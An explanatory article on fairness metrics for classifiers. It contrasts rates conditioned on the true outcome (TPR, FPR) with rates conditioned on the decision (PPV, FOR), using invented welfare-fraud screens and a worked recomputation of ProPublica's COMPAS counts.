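# Conditioning on the true outcome versus on the decision: what TPR and FPR parity, and PPV and FOR parity, each measure

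## The two questions one table of results can answer

Courts, banks, hospitals and welfare offices make yes-or-no decisions about people before they know the fact that matters most to the decision. A judge jails or releases a defendant without knowing whether that person would commit a crime while waiting for trial. A bank grants or refuses a loan without knowing whether the borrower will repay. These institutions now often use a statistical model to predict the missing fact. Researchers in algorithmic fairness, a field that spans computer science, statistics, law and philosophy, study whether such predictions and the decisions based on them are fair. Much of their work concerns differences between social groups, such as races or sexes.

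Many of the field's tests compare decisions with outcomes, one group at a time, and the comparison can run in two directions. An auditor can start with people who had the same outcome, such as everyone who stayed out of trouble, and check how the court treated them. Or the auditor can start with people the court treated the same way, such as everyone it labelled dangerous, and check how they turned out. Both calculations use the same records but produce different numbers, and a decision rule can look equal across groups in one direction and very unequal in the other.

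### Outcome, decision and group

The auditor needs three facts about each person. The *outcome*, Y, is 1 if the event being predicted actually occurred and 0 if it did not. The event may lie in the future, like a missed loan payment. It may also have already happened without anyone being sure of it, as Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) point out in the *Classification* chapter of *Fairness and Machine Learning*, using the example of financial fraud. The *decision*, D, is the yes-or-no output of the model or rule, where D = 1 means it flagged or selected the person. The *group*, A, is the social category the auditor wants to compare across.

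Which answer counts as 1 is a convention, and it confuses people. In hiring, a "positive" is usually the good result. In predicting loan default, it is usually the bad one, so a false positive means nearly the opposite of what it means in hiring. Mitchell and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, code a granted loan as D = 1 and a refused loan as D = 0, but a few pages later they illustrate the D = 0 case with people who got their loans. The slip is small and the paper is careful, so it is worth writing down the coding before computing anything.

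Here is an example with invented numbers. A welfare agency runs a screen over 2,000 people to decide whom to investigate for fraud. Y = 1 means that the person committed fraud ("guilty", for short) and D = 1 means that the screen flagged the person. Half of the people belong to Group 1 and half to Group 2. In Group 1, 500 of the 1,000 are guilty; in Group 2, 200 of the 1,000 are. The share of a group for whom Y = 1 is its *base rate*, which doctors call prevalence, so the base rates are 50% and 20%. The example also assumes that the truth about everyone eventually comes out, even about people whom the agency never investigated. (Real agencies rarely have it so easy.)

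Crossing outcome with decision sorts each group into four cells:

| | Guilty (Y = 1) | Innocent (Y = 0) | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged (D = 1)** | True positives (TP) | False positives (FP) | Everyone flagged |
| **Not flagged (D = 0)** | False negatives (FN) | True negatives (TN) | Everyone not flagged |
| **Column total** | Everyone guilty | Everyone innocent | The whole group |

"True" or "false" indicates whether the decision matched the outcome, and "positive" or "negative" indicates what the decision was. So a false negative is a guilty person whom the screen did not flag, and a false positive is an innocent person whom it flagged. Machine-learning texts call this table a confusion matrix.

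### The same people over two denominators

Suppose that the agency's screen produces these results for Group 2:

| Group 2 | Guilty | Innocent | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 160 | 160 | 320 |
| **Not flagged** | 40 | 640 | 680 |
| **Column total** | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The top left cell shows the 160 people who are both guilty and flagged. The screen flagged 80% of the guilty people (160 of 200), but 50% of the people it flagged were guilty (160 of 320).

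Both percentages are correct. The 80% is the share *flagged among the guilty*, and the 50% is the share *guilty among the flagged*. Both have the same numerator, 160 people, but the denominator changes from a column total to a row total. Statisticians call each figure a conditional rate, meaning the share of a chosen set of people who have some property. The words "among" or "given that" introduce the set, whose size is the denominator. Barocas and colleagues move between the two families of rates by swapping "event" and "condition", which changes the denominator in the same way.

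Four of these rates carry most of the argument about fairness. Two of them divide by column totals:

- The *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of guilty people whom the screen flagged. For Group 2 it is 160/200, or 80%.
- The *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of innocent people whom the screen flagged. For Group 2 it is 160/800, or 20%.

The other two divide by row totals:

- The *positive predictive value* (PPV) is the share of flagged people who are guilty. For Group 2 it is 160/320, or 50%.
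- The *false omission rate* (FOR) is the share of people not flagged who are guilty all the same. For Group 2 it is 40/680, or about 5.9%.

Machine-learning practitioners call the TPR recall and the PPV precision. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Framing the AI Fairness Question* explains that when a university predicts which students will graduate, precision leaves out every student who was not predicted to graduate, and recall leaves out every student who did not graduate.

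### The first screen

The Group 2 results above come from what can be called the *first screen*. Here they are beside its results for Group 1.

| First screen | TP | FN | FP | TN | TPR | FPR | PPV | FOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 (base rate 50%) | 400 | 100 | 100 | 400 | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| Group 2 (base rate 20%) | 160 | 40 | 160 | 640 | 80% | 20% | 50% | 5.9% |

The TPR and the FPR are the same in both groups. Researchers call equality of a rate across groups *parity*, so the first screen has TPR parity and FPR parity. The question "Given what I actually did, how likely is the screen to flag me?" therefore has the same answer in both groups. In either group, an innocent person has a one-in-five chance of being investigated, and a guilty person has a one-in-five chance of avoiding investigation.

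An investigator opening a flagged person's file would ask how likely they are to find fraud. The answer is four times in five in Group 1 and one time in two in Group 2. Among the people the screen cleared, one in five in Group 1 is guilty, against roughly one in seventeen in Group 2. Flags are therefore more often correct in Group 1 and clearances in Group 2.

Two people could disagree about the 160 false positives in Group 2 without either getting a fact wrong. A member of Group 2 might object that half of the people under investigation in that group are innocent, compared with only a fifth in Group 1. The agency might reply that it flags 20% of innocent people in each group. The member is dividing the 160 by everyone flagged in Group 2, while the agency is dividing it by everyone innocent in Group 2. Group 2 has more innocent people than Group 1, 800 against 500, so the same 20% rate produces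 more false positives there.

Overall accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, does not settle the disagreement. For the first screen it is 80% in both groups, so a report that gave only accuracy would omit the difference in how often a flag is correct.

Parity also doesn't measure how well a screen works. Carnegie Mellon University's course notes *Algorithmic Fairness (Lecture 15)* (2021) describe a judge who rolls a twenty-sided die for each defendant and jails only those for whom it lands on 1. The judge's false positive rate and true positive rate are both 5% for every group, so 95% of the people who will go on to offend are released. If the welfare agency used the die, it would have TPR and FPR parity. It would not have PPV parity, because people picked at random are guilty at their group's base rate, so 50% of those flagged in Group 1 would be guilty, compared with 20%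 in Group 2.

### The second screen

A different screen, run over the same 2,000 people, gives these results.

| Second screen | TP | FN | FP | TN | TPR | FPR | PPV | FOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 (base rate 50%) | 480 | 20 | 320 | 180 | 96% | 64% | 60% | 10% |
| Group 2 (base rate 20%) | 120 | 80 | 80 | 720 | 60% | 10% | 60% | 10% |

The second screen's row-total rates match across groups, so it has PPV parity and FOR parity. In both groups, 60% of flagged people and 10% of cleared people are guilty. Once an investigator knows whether a person was flagged or cleared, knowing their group doesn't change the probability that they are guilty.

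The screen treats people who behaved the same way differently depending on their group. An innocent person has a 64% chance of being investigated in Group 1 and a 10% chance in Group 2. The screen misses 4% of guilty people in Group 1 and 40% in Group 2. Anyone who wants to avoid an investigation, guilty or innocent, is therefore better off in Group 2. The screen flags 800 of the 1,000 people in Group 1 and only 200 of the 1,000 in Group 2, a far wider gap than the one between the base rates.

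The arithmetic in both tables is correct, and the two sets of rates differ because the groups have unequal base rates. Statisticians call the equalities that the first screen satisfies *separation* and those that the second screen satisfies *sufficiency*.

Mitchell and colleagues associate rates that condition on the outcome more with the concerns of the people the model assesses. FPR parity, for instance, reflects the concern of "innocent" defendants, who can ask why others as innocent as they are had a better chance of release. They associate rates that condition on the decision with the decision-maker, who has only the prediction to go on when choosing. This is a useful starting point, but the match is loose. A person in Group 2 flagged by the first screen has good reason to care that half of that group's flags are wrong, which is a complaint about PPV.

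### When the denominator goes missing

The two kinds of rate are hard to confuse in a table but easy to confuse in a sentence, because a writer can name the numerator and leave out the denominator. A set of 2026 course notes from the University of Washington defines the false negative rate as "the fraction of examples predicted negative but assigned a positive true label", without specifying which examples form the denominator. In Group 2 under the first screen, 40 guilty people were not flagged. They make up 4% of the whole group, 5.9% of the people not flagged and 20% of the guilty. Only the worked example in the notes shows that the last of these is the false negative rate. In that example, a model turns away 2 of 5 students who deserved admission, for a rate of 0.4.

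A more serious case is the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, which many newcomers will consult. It defines the false positive rate as the number of people wrongly predicted to have a trait divided by the number *predicted* to have it, which is a row total. This is actually the false discovery rate, or 100% minus the PPV. The false positive rate divides by the number of people who do *not* have the trait.

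An auditor who followed the encyclopedia's sentence would reach the wrong verdict on both screens. For the first screen, the auditor would compute 20% and 50% and report that the false positive rates differ, when both are actually 20%. For the second, the auditor would compute 40% and 40% and report that the rates are equal, when they are actually 64% and 10%. An earlier passage in the same entry uses the right denominator, because it describes a comparison among people who did not go on to reoffend.

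### The same distinction in medicine

Doctors had worked this out well before anyone applied it to machine learning. In *Statistical Problems in Assessing Methods of Medical Diagnosis* (1947), the statistician Jacob Yerushalmy compared four kinds of chest X-ray for detecting tuberculosis. He used *sensitivity*, the probability of correctly diagnosing people who have the signs of disease, and *specificity*, the probability of correctly diagnosing people who do not. Sensitivity is the TPR, and specificity is 100% minus the FPR. Writers often credit Yerushalmy with inventing both measures, but *On the Origin of Sensitivity and Specificity* (Binney, 2021) traces the ideas to blood tests for syphilis in the early 1900s.

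A doctor who wants to know how likely a patient is to be ill, given a positive test, needs the row totals instead. *Clinical Epidemiology Rounds* (1981), a guide for clinicians in the *Canadian Medical Association Journal*, prints both kinds of rate under one two-by-two table. It labels sensitivity and specificity "stable properties" of a test and the predictive values "frequency-dependent" ones.

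The guide's main example is an exercise test for narrowed heart arteries, given to 195 men, 53% of whom had the condition. The test had a sensitivity of 53% and a specificity of 92%, and 89% of the men who tested positive were ill. The guide then keeps the sensitivity and specificity fixed and supposes that only one man in six has the condition. The PPV drops to 57%, and the FOR, which is the share of men with a negative result who are ill, drops from 37% to 9%. As in the first screen of claimants, the rates calculated from row totals change with the base rate even when those calculated from column totals are held fixed.

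Sensitivity and specificity are not always stable from one group to another, as a footnote in the same guide shows. The original study also tested women, about one in six of whom had the condition. The test's sensitivity was 50% for women, close to the figure for men. Its specificity was 78%, which the guide also describes as close to the men's figure, but the test gave a false alarm to 22% of healthy women and only 8% of healthy men. Of the women who tested positive, 33% were ill, compared with 89% of the men. The women's lower base rate alone would have reduced the figure from 89% to 57%, and most of the remaining fall came from the extra false alarms.

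## How to tell which family a metric belongs to

Verma and Rubin (2018), in *Fairness Definitions Explained*, counted more than twenty notions of fairness that researchers had proposed within a few years. Several have similar names but refer to different calculations, so it's safer to ignore the name and rewrite the metric as a sentence of the form "of those who ..., the share who ...".

Each metric can be written as "of those ___, the share ___". The first blank describes the denominator, which determines the metric's family. Precision is "of those whom the screen flagged, the share who are guilty", so it conditions on the decision. Recall is "of those who are guilty, the share whom the screen flagged", so it conditions on the outcome. Neither blank mentions the group. The auditor computes the metric separately for each group and compares the results.

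*Through the Fairness Lens* (2023), which evaluates software that decides whether two database records refer to the same thing, writes a metric as Pr(α | β), where β is the first blank and α is the second.

The table applies the rule to all eight rates that an auditor can compute from the four cells.

| Rate | Of those who ..., the share who ... | Formula | Complement | Other names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
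| **Conditions on the outcome** | | | | |
| TPR | are guilty / got flagged | TP / (TP + FN) | FNR | Recall, sensitivity |
| FNR | are guilty / escaped a flag | FN / (TP + FN) | TPR | Miss rate |
| FPR | are innocent / got flagged | FP / (FP + TN) | TNR | False alarm rate |
| TNR | are innocent / escaped a flag | TN / (FP + TN) | FPR | Specificity |
| **Conditions on the decision** | | | | |
| PPV | got flagged / are guilty | TP / (TP + FP) | FDR | Precision |
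| FDR | got flagged / are innocent | FP / (TP + FP) | PPV | Failure prediction error |
| FOR | escaped a flag / are guilty | FN / (FN + TN) | NPV | Success prediction error |
| NPV | escaped a flag / are innocent | TN / (FN + TN) | FOR | |

Each of the four cells in the confusion matrix is the numerator of two rates, one in each family, so a phrase like "false positive" identifies a cell but not the denominator.

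The rule also works for metrics that average a risk score instead of counting decisions. "Balance for the positive class" compares the average score of people with Y = 1 across groups, so it conditions on the outcome. Smith, Gao and Gronsbell (2025) accordingly list it under separation in the R package *fairmetrics*.

### Separation and sufficiency as pairs of parities

Separation means that the decision is independent of the group, given the outcome. For every decision d, outcome y and group a,

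P(D = d | Y = y, A = a) = P(D = d | Y = y).

Sufficiency swaps the decision and the outcome:

P(Y = y | D = d, A = a) = P(Y = y | D = d).

Under separation, if we already know that a person is innocent, learning their group doesn't help us predict whether the screen flagged them. Under sufficiency, if we already know whether the screen flagged a person, learning their group doesn't help us predict whether they are guilty.

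D and Y each take two values, so each definition contains four equations. For separation they are parity in the TPR, the FNR, the FPR and the TNR, but two of these are redundant. The screen either flags a guilty person or does not, so FNR = 1 − TPR in every group. If the TPRs of Groups 1 and 2 are equal, then

FNR₁ = 1 − TPR₁ = 1 − TPR₂ = FNR₂.

The same steps in reverse lead from FNR parity to TPR parity. The same argument applies to the FPR and TNR, the PPV and FDR, and the FOR and NPV, so parity in a rate always implies parity in its complement.

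Separation is TPR parity plus FPR parity, and sufficiency is PPV parity plus FOR parity. Neither parity in a pair implies the other. For example, the TPR is measured among guilty people and the FPR among innocent people, so a screen can have one rate equal across groups without the other being equal.

Verma and Rubin have a real example in which both criteria are half satisfied. They trained a standard classifier on a dataset of 1,000 German loan applicants, coding good credit as the positive class, and compared married or divorced men with married or divorced women:

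| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| TPR | 86% | 86% |
| FPR | 70% | 55% |
| PPV | 73% | 74% |
| NPV | 49% | 63% |

The classifier fails both separation and sufficiency, even though the TPRs for men and women match and the PPVs nearly do. Among applicants who really had bad credit, it rated 70% of the men and 55% of the women as good (the FPR). Among applicants it rated as bad, 51% of the men and 37% of the women really had good credit (the FOR, or 100% minus the NPV). An auditor who checked only the TPR and the PPV, one rate from each family, would have missed both failures.

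### Ratio tests treat a rate and its complement differently

Real groups' rates almost never match exactly, but auditors can measure the gap by subtracting one group's rate from the other's. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) points out that switching from the true positive and true negative rates to the corresponding error rates only reverses the sign of the difference. If a screen finds 95% of guilty people in one group and 90% in another, the first group's TPR is five points higher and its FNR is five points lower (5% versus 10%).

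Dividing the rates gives a different impression of the disparity. For the same decisions about the same people, the ratio of the TPRs is 90/95, or about 0.95, which looks close to parity. But the ratio of the FNRs is 5/10, or 0.5, which means a guilty person in one group is twice as likely to escape.

Yeh, Metevier and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Relationship Between Difference and Ratio-Based Fairness Metrics*, prove a short formula that explains the discrepancy. If the ratio is the smaller rate over the larger, then

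1 − ratio = difference / larger rate.

The difference is five points either way, but that is a shortfall of about 5% when divided by 95% and 50% when divided by 10%. The larger shortfall always comes from whichever of the two complementary rates averages below 50% across the groups. For a screen that works reasonably well, that is usually the error rate.

Smith and colleagues give an example from a hospital dataset, in which a model predicts which patients will die within 28 days of admission. The FPR is 8% for women and 3% for men, a ratio of 2.67. The package doesn't print the TNRs, but they must be 92% and 97%, a ratio of 0.95.

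The choice matters most when an auditor applies a fixed cut-off to the ratio. The best-known cut-off is the *four-fifths rule* from US employment regulation. Under this rule, federal agencies generally regard a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The R package *fairmodels* (2021) uses the same threshold by default for every metric, though its documentation advises users to consider whether another suits their case. If two groups have TPRs of 95% and 90%, the TPR ratio is about 0.95 and the screen passes, but their FNRs are 5% and 10%, so it fails on the FNR with a ratio of 0.5.

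Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022) note in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* that even for selection rates, computing the ratio from "no" decisions instead of "yes" decisions generally changes its value. The regulation specifies selection, but anyone who applies the four-fifths rule to other rates has to choose which outcome to count. They also report that courts give more weight to tests of statistical significance than to the rule. According to *Common fairness metrics*, a guide to the Python toolkit Fairlearn, the rule is not valid outside US federal employment law.

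Researchers disagree about whether to use ratios. *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning* (2015) recommends against them because they grow very fast when positive outcomes are rare and are easy to misread. *No-Free-Fairness* (2026) favors them, arguing that differences understate disparities when the risk is low. The disagreement is about whether a doubling from 1% to 2% should count as a large disparity, not about the arithmetic.

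Yeh and colleagues prefer ratios to differences unless an application gives a specific reason to use differences. If a model wrongly labels 2% of harmless Black defendants and 1% of harmless white defendants as dangerous, the difference is one percentage point, but the Black defendants face twice the risk. Yeh and colleagues also argue that the ratio's shortfall from 1 is never smaller than the difference, so limiting the shortfall also limits the difference. The five sets of authors they asked had used differences simply because earlier papers did.

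That guarantee is correct, but it doesn't tell an auditor whether to use a rate or its complement in the ratio. If a screen catches every guilty person in one group and 95% in the other, its TPR ratio is 0.95, but its FNR ratio is zero. A ratio is hard to interpret unless the two underlying rates are reported with it.

Combined measures can hide which rate determines the result. Fairlearn's equalized-odds ratio is the smaller of the TPR ratio and the FPR ratio. A good screen has high TPRs and low FPRs, so a five-point gap in the FPR will usually lower the result far more than a five-point gap in the TPR.

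### Confusing names

The following names are common in papers and software. The last column gives the answer from the "of those who" rule.

| Name | What it compares | Conditions on |
|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | TPR or FNR | Outcome |
| Predictive equality | FPR | Outcome |
| Equalized odds, conditional procedure accuracy equality, positive rate parity | TPR and FPR | Outcome |
| Predictive parity, outcome test | PPV, and sometimes NPV as well | Decision |
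| Conditional use accuracy equality, predictive value parity | PPV and NPV | Decision |
| Demographic parity, statistical parity, equal acceptance rate | Selection rate | Neither |

"Predictive equality" and "predictive parity" are probably the most confusing pair of names, because they mean the same thing in ordinary English. Predictive equality compares FPRs, while predictive parity compares PPVs. The second screen has predictive parity, but its FPRs differ widely between groups.

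"Predictive parity" is also ambiguous. Verma and Rubin use it for parity in the PPV alone, while some later authors use it for parity in both predictive values, which amounts to full sufficiency. Smith and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by naming "positive predictive parity" and "negative predictive parity" separately. Hardt (2017), in the Berkeley course lecture *Intro to observational fairness criteria*, uses "predictive value parity" for the two together. He writes the negative half as P(Y = 1 | C = 0), where C is the decision. This is the FOR rather than the NPV, but parity in one is equivalent to parity in the other.

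Hardt calls TPR and FPR parity together "positive rate parity", which may confuse readers because Yeh and colleagues use "positive rate" to mean the selection rate.

The most descriptive names come from Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017), in *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments*. "Conditional procedure accuracy" is accuracy given the actual outcome, and it shows how well the procedure classifies people whose outcomes are already known. "Conditional use accuracy" is accuracy given the prediction. They chose "use" because a court using a risk assessment knows the prediction but not the outcome. They prefer "failure prediction error" and "success prediction error" to "false discovery rate" and "false omission rate", which they associate with statistical tests of a null hypothesis. Their preferred terms depend on which outcome is coded as positive. In their examples it is a new arrest,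 which they call a "failure".

Berk and colleagues also use "separation" to mean that everyone can be classified perfectly. When they write that two kinds of fairness conflict unless there is separation, they don't mean equalized odds by it.

Some sources also make plain mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia's definition of the false positive rate actually describes the FDR. Verma and Rubin give the right formula for the FOR but describe it as the probability of a positive case "to be incorrectly rejected", which most readers would take to be the FNR. Later they give the FPRs of men and women as 70% and 55%, but shortly afterward report that both "FPRs" are 14%, which is actually the FNR for each group.

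Metric names are no more reliable in software documentation. TruEra's *Fairness Metrics* lists "acceptance rate ratio" as another name for its ratio of PPVs, while Verma and Rubin list "equal acceptance rate" as a name for equal selection rates. The TruEra page also gives the formula, TP / (TP + FP), whose denominator counts all positive decisions, so the metric conditions on the decision.

### Measures outside both families

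Some popular measures have neither the outcome nor the decision in the first blank, or have a mixture of both. Here are five of them for the two screens.

| | First screen, Group 1 | First screen, Group 2 | Second screen, Group 1 | Second screen, Group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 50% | 32% | 80% | 20% |
| Overall accuracy | 80% | 80% | 66% | 84% |
| F1 | 80% | 62% | 74% | 60% |
| False negatives per false positive | 1 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 1 |
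| Share of all false positives | 38% | 62% | 80% | 20% |

The *selection rate* is the share of everyone in the group whom the screen flagged. Researchers call equal selection rates across groups independence or demographic parity. This criterion doesn't use the true outcome. Hardt points out that it rules out even a perfect classifier when base rates differ. A screen that made no mistakes would flag 50% of Group 1 and 20% of Group 2.

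*Overall accuracy* also has everyone in the first blank, so β is empty in the Pr(α | β) notation. It counts both kinds of error together, so groups can have equal accuracy but very different mistakes. Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026) give an extreme example in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*. One of two men and one of two women would repay a loan. A lender that approves both men and refuses both women is right half the time for each sex, but its TPR and FPR are 100% for men and 0% for women.

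*F1* is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN). It mixes the two families, since precision conditions on the decision and recall conditions on the outcome. A difference in F1 between groups can therefore come from precision, recall or both. In the first screen, it comes entirely from precision, because recall is 80% in both groups.

The *ratio of false negatives to false positives* divides one cell of the table by another, rather than by a number of people. Berk and colleagues call equality of this ratio across groups "treatment equality" and show how the ratio changes with the base rate. In their invented parole data, the FNR and the FPR are both 40% for women and for men. The women's table has 200 false negatives and 200 false positives, while the men's has 400 and 200, solely because more of the men fail on parole.

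TruEra also uses the name "treatment equality", but divides the false positive rate by the false negative rate instead of using counts. This can reverse the result. Under the first screen, both rates are 20% in both groups, so the ratio of rates is 1 in each group and the screen passes. It fails by counts, because Group 1 has one false positive per false negative and Group 2 has four.

A *group's share of all errors* puts the group in the second blank: "of those whom the screen wrongly flagged, the share who belong to Group 2". This share depends on the group's size as well as on how the screen treats its members. Group 2 accounts for 62% of the first screen's false positives. If the agency screened twice as many people from Group 2 and changed nothing else, the figure would rise to 76%, although nobody's chance of being wrongly flagged would have changed. Such a figure may be useful for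 deciding where to send help, but it doesn't show that the screen treats either group worse.

### More than two classes

Many decisions have more than two possible results, such as when a lender sorts applicants into prime, subprime and high-risk tiers. The two definitions still apply, with d and y ranging over all the tiers, and the first blank still identifies the family. However, neither definition reduces to just two parities anymore.

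With two classes, there is only one possible wrong answer for each true class, so the rate of correct answers determines the rate of wrong ones. With three classes, there are two possible wrong answers, and each true class has three rates that add up to 100%. An auditor must therefore check two rates per true class, or six in total. In general, K classes require K(K − 1) checks for each pair of groups.

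Grazioso and colleagues split separation into two conditions. *Diagonal Equality* requires each class to have the same recall in every group. For instance, the same share of truly subprime people must be rated subprime in every group. *Off-diagonal Equality* requires each specific kind of mistake to be equally common in every group.

Suppose the lender rates 80% of truly subprime applicants correctly in both groups, but rates the other 20% as prime in one group and as high-risk in the other. Diagonal Equality can hold here, but separation fails because the errors help applicants in one group and harm those in the other.

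Grazioso and colleagues describe both conditions as relaxations of separation, but they also prove that exact Off-diagonal Equality is equivalent to full separation. The rates of the different mistakes add up to 100% minus the recall, so if every mistake rate matches across groups, the recall must match too. Off-diagonal Equality and separation differ only when the auditor allows some tolerance. With three tiers, for example, two mistake rates could each differ by 5 points in the same direction, making the recall differ by 10.

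For sufficiency they propose *multi-class predictive parity*, which requires that, for each class, the share of people assigned to that class who really belong there is the same in every group. With two classes, this means PPV parity and NPV parity, which together are equivalent to sufficiency and stronger than what "predictive parity" usually means. With three or more classes, it is weaker than sufficiency. For example, if 90% of the applicants rated prime are prime in both groups, the condition holds for that tier even if the remaining 10% are subprime in one group and high-risk in the other.

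A metric's name can also be misleading. Grazioso and colleagues found an earlier multi-class metric called "overall accuracy equality" that adds up the precision for each class, so it conditions on the decision despite its name.

When there are more than two classes, auditors often collapse them into one against the rest, such as prime against everything else, and then use the ordinary rates. Grazioso and colleagues tested this on two datasets and concluded that it usually understates disparities. In an income dataset recoded into three classes, the largest equalized-odds gap between the sexes was 33 percentage points. Collapsing the model's predictions gave gaps of 9, 33 or 18 points, depending on which class they singled out.

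Some of that understatement arises because the three-class figure is the largest gap over all the classes, while each collapsed figure covers only one class. An auditor who had run all three collapsed versions of the income data would have found the 33-point gap. In the student dataset, with groups defined by gender and international status, the three-class gap was 61 points, and the collapsed versions showed gaps of only 43, 45 and 40. Part of this shortfall may be because the figures are averages over ten test splits, and the class with the largest gap can change from split to split.

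## A worked audit: the COMPAS risk score computed both ways

The choice between the two families of rates became a public controversy in May 2016, when the investigative newsroom ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, was biased against Black people. Northpointe, the company that sells COMPAS, analyzed the same data and concluded that the tool was unbiased. ProPublica had published its counts, so anyone can check both claims with simple arithmetic.

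### The tool, the sample and the cut-off

COMPAS stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), the article that started the dispute, reports that Broward County, Florida, uses it to score nearly everyone soon after booking them into jail. Judges see the scores when they decide whom to release before trial. The score for general recidivism runs from 1 to 10, and Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, labels 1 to 4 Low, 5 to 7 Medium and 8 to 10 High.

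Angwin and colleagues trace the scores to 137 questions, none of them about race. Northpointe, which has called itself Equivant since 2017, disputes the number, stating in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of the 137 items assess a person's needs and play no part in the risk score. The company keeps its formula secret, but an audit of this kind needs only each person's label, outcome and group.

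ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains where these came from. The sheriff's office released the scores of 18,610 people from 2013 and 2014. ProPublica kept those scored before trial and matched them to court records by name and date of birth, with an error rate of about 4% in a random check of 400 cases. For the counts below, it also set out to drop anyone with less than two years of follow-up. That left 7,214 people, of whom 3,696 were Black and 2,454 were white. (ProPublica made a mistake in this last step. Correcting it changes the base rates and predictive values but barely affects the FPR and FNR, as Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found.)

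In the terms of the earlier examples:

- Y = 1 means that the person had a new arrest within two years. ProPublica left out traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date. Crimes that never led to an arrest don't count either.
- D = 1 means that COMPAS rated the person Medium or High, which ProPublica called "higher risk". ProPublica merged the two because Northpointe's own guide advised that supervision agencies take more interest in both than in low scores.
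- A is the person's race, as the sheriff's office recorded it.

Here D is the label COMPAS assigned, not the judge's decision. One Broward judge told Angwin and colleagues that he hadn't relied on COMPAS in a couple of years. The counts therefore show whom COMPAS labelled as risky, but not whom the court kept in jail.

| | New arrest | No new arrest | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Black, higher risk** | 1,369 | 805 | 2,174 |
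| **Black, low risk** | 532 | 990 | 1,522 |
| **Black, column total** | 1,901 | 1,795 | 3,696 |
| **White, higher risk** | 505 | 349 | 854 |
| **White, low risk** | 461 | 1,139 | 1,600 |
| **White, column total** | 966 | 1,488 | 2,454 |

ProPublica printed this table with outcomes as rows and labels as columns, so its row totals are the column totals here. It also used "survived", a term from medical statistics, for people with no new arrest.

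### Computing the rates

The rates that condition on the outcome use the column totals as denominators. Of the 1,795 Black defendants with no new arrest, COMPAS rated 805 as higher risk, so the FPR is 805/1,795, or 44.8%. Of the 1,901 with a new arrest, it rated 532 as low risk, so the FNR is 532/1,901, or 28.0%.

Dividing by the row totals gives the rates that condition on the risk label. Of the 2,174 Black defendants whom COMPAS rated as higher risk, 1,369 had a new arrest, so the PPV is 63.0%. Of the 1,522 whom it rated as low risk, 532 had a new arrest, so the FOR is 35.0%.

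Here are the four main rates and their complements for both groups.

| Rate | Black | White | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Conditions on the outcome** | | | |
| FPR | 805/1,795 = 44.8% | 349/1,488 = 23.5% | 21.4 |
| TNR | 990/1,795 = 55.2% | 1,139/1,488 = 76.5% | 21.4 |
| FNR | 532/1,901 = 28.0% | 461/966 = 47.7% | 19.7 |
| TPR | 1,369/1,901 = 72.0% | 505/966 = 52.3% | 19.7 |
| **Conditions on the label** | | | |
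| PPV | 1,369/2,174 = 63.0% | 505/854 = 59.1% | 3.8 |
| FDR | 805/2,174 = 37.0% | 349/854 = 40.9% | 3.8 |
| FOR | 532/1,522 = 35.0% | 461/1,600 = 28.8% | 6.1 |
| NPV | 990/1,522 = 65.0% | 1,139/1,600 = 71.2% | 6.1 |

The base rates are 51.4% for Black defendants (1,901/3,696) and 39.4% for white defendants (966/2,454).

ProPublica compared how COMPAS had labelled defendants with the same outcome, and its findings were correct. Among defendants with no new arrest, COMPAS rated 45% of Black people and 23% of white people as higher risk. Among defendants with a new arrest, it rated 28% of Black people and 48% of white people as low risk. Northpointe compared the outcomes of defendants with the same label, and its findings were also correct, or nearly so. Among defendants rated higher risk, 37% of Black people and 41% of white people had no new arrest.

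COMPAS is therefore closer to the second screen than to the first, but it doesn't fully satisfy sufficiency. The low-risk label was wrong for 35% of the Black defendants who received it and 29% of the white defendants. In the law review article *Debating Algorithmic Fairness*, Hamilton (2019) tested whether gaps this large could easily arise by chance if the true rates were equal. In a slightly smaller sample of 5,278 people, she found p-values below 0.01 for the PPV and below 0.0001 for the NPV, and noted that Northpointe had reported no such test. The same kind of test on the counts above gives about 0.05 for the PPV and 0.0002 for the NPV. In the larger sample, the PPV gap is therefore borderline, but the NPV gap is hard to attribute to chance.

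Hamilton's conclusion that Northpointe's preferred measures show a disparate impact on Black defendants is doubtful, because a mistaken low-risk label usually helps the person who gets it. In both rows of the table, Black defendants were rearrested more often than white defendants with the same label, so the labels, if anything, understated Black defendants' chance of rearrest compared with that of white defendants.

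### Changing the cut-off

In *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, published in the US courts' journal *Federal Probation*, Flores, Lowenkamp and Bechtel objected that by splitting the scores into two groups, ProPublica forced a yes-or-no prediction on a tool with three levels of risk. They also objected that Northpointe had designed the recidivism scales for people on probation or parole, not for pretrial defendants. ProPublica answered a similar point by saying that Broward County mainly used the scores for pretrial release. An audit of the county's practice has to use the county's cases, even if the county was misusing the tool.

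Flores and colleagues give the rearrest rates at each of the three levels, using the same 5,278 people as Hamilton:

| Share with a new arrest | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 29% | 35% |
| Medium | 53% | 56% |
| High | 73% | 75% |

The gaps at Medium and High are only three and two points. Merging the two levels probably widens the gap, because Black defendants' scores were spread evenly from 1 to 10 while white defendants' scores clustered at the low end. A Black defendant in the merged category was therefore more likely than a white defendant to have a High rating. Merging doesn't affect the six-point gap at Low.

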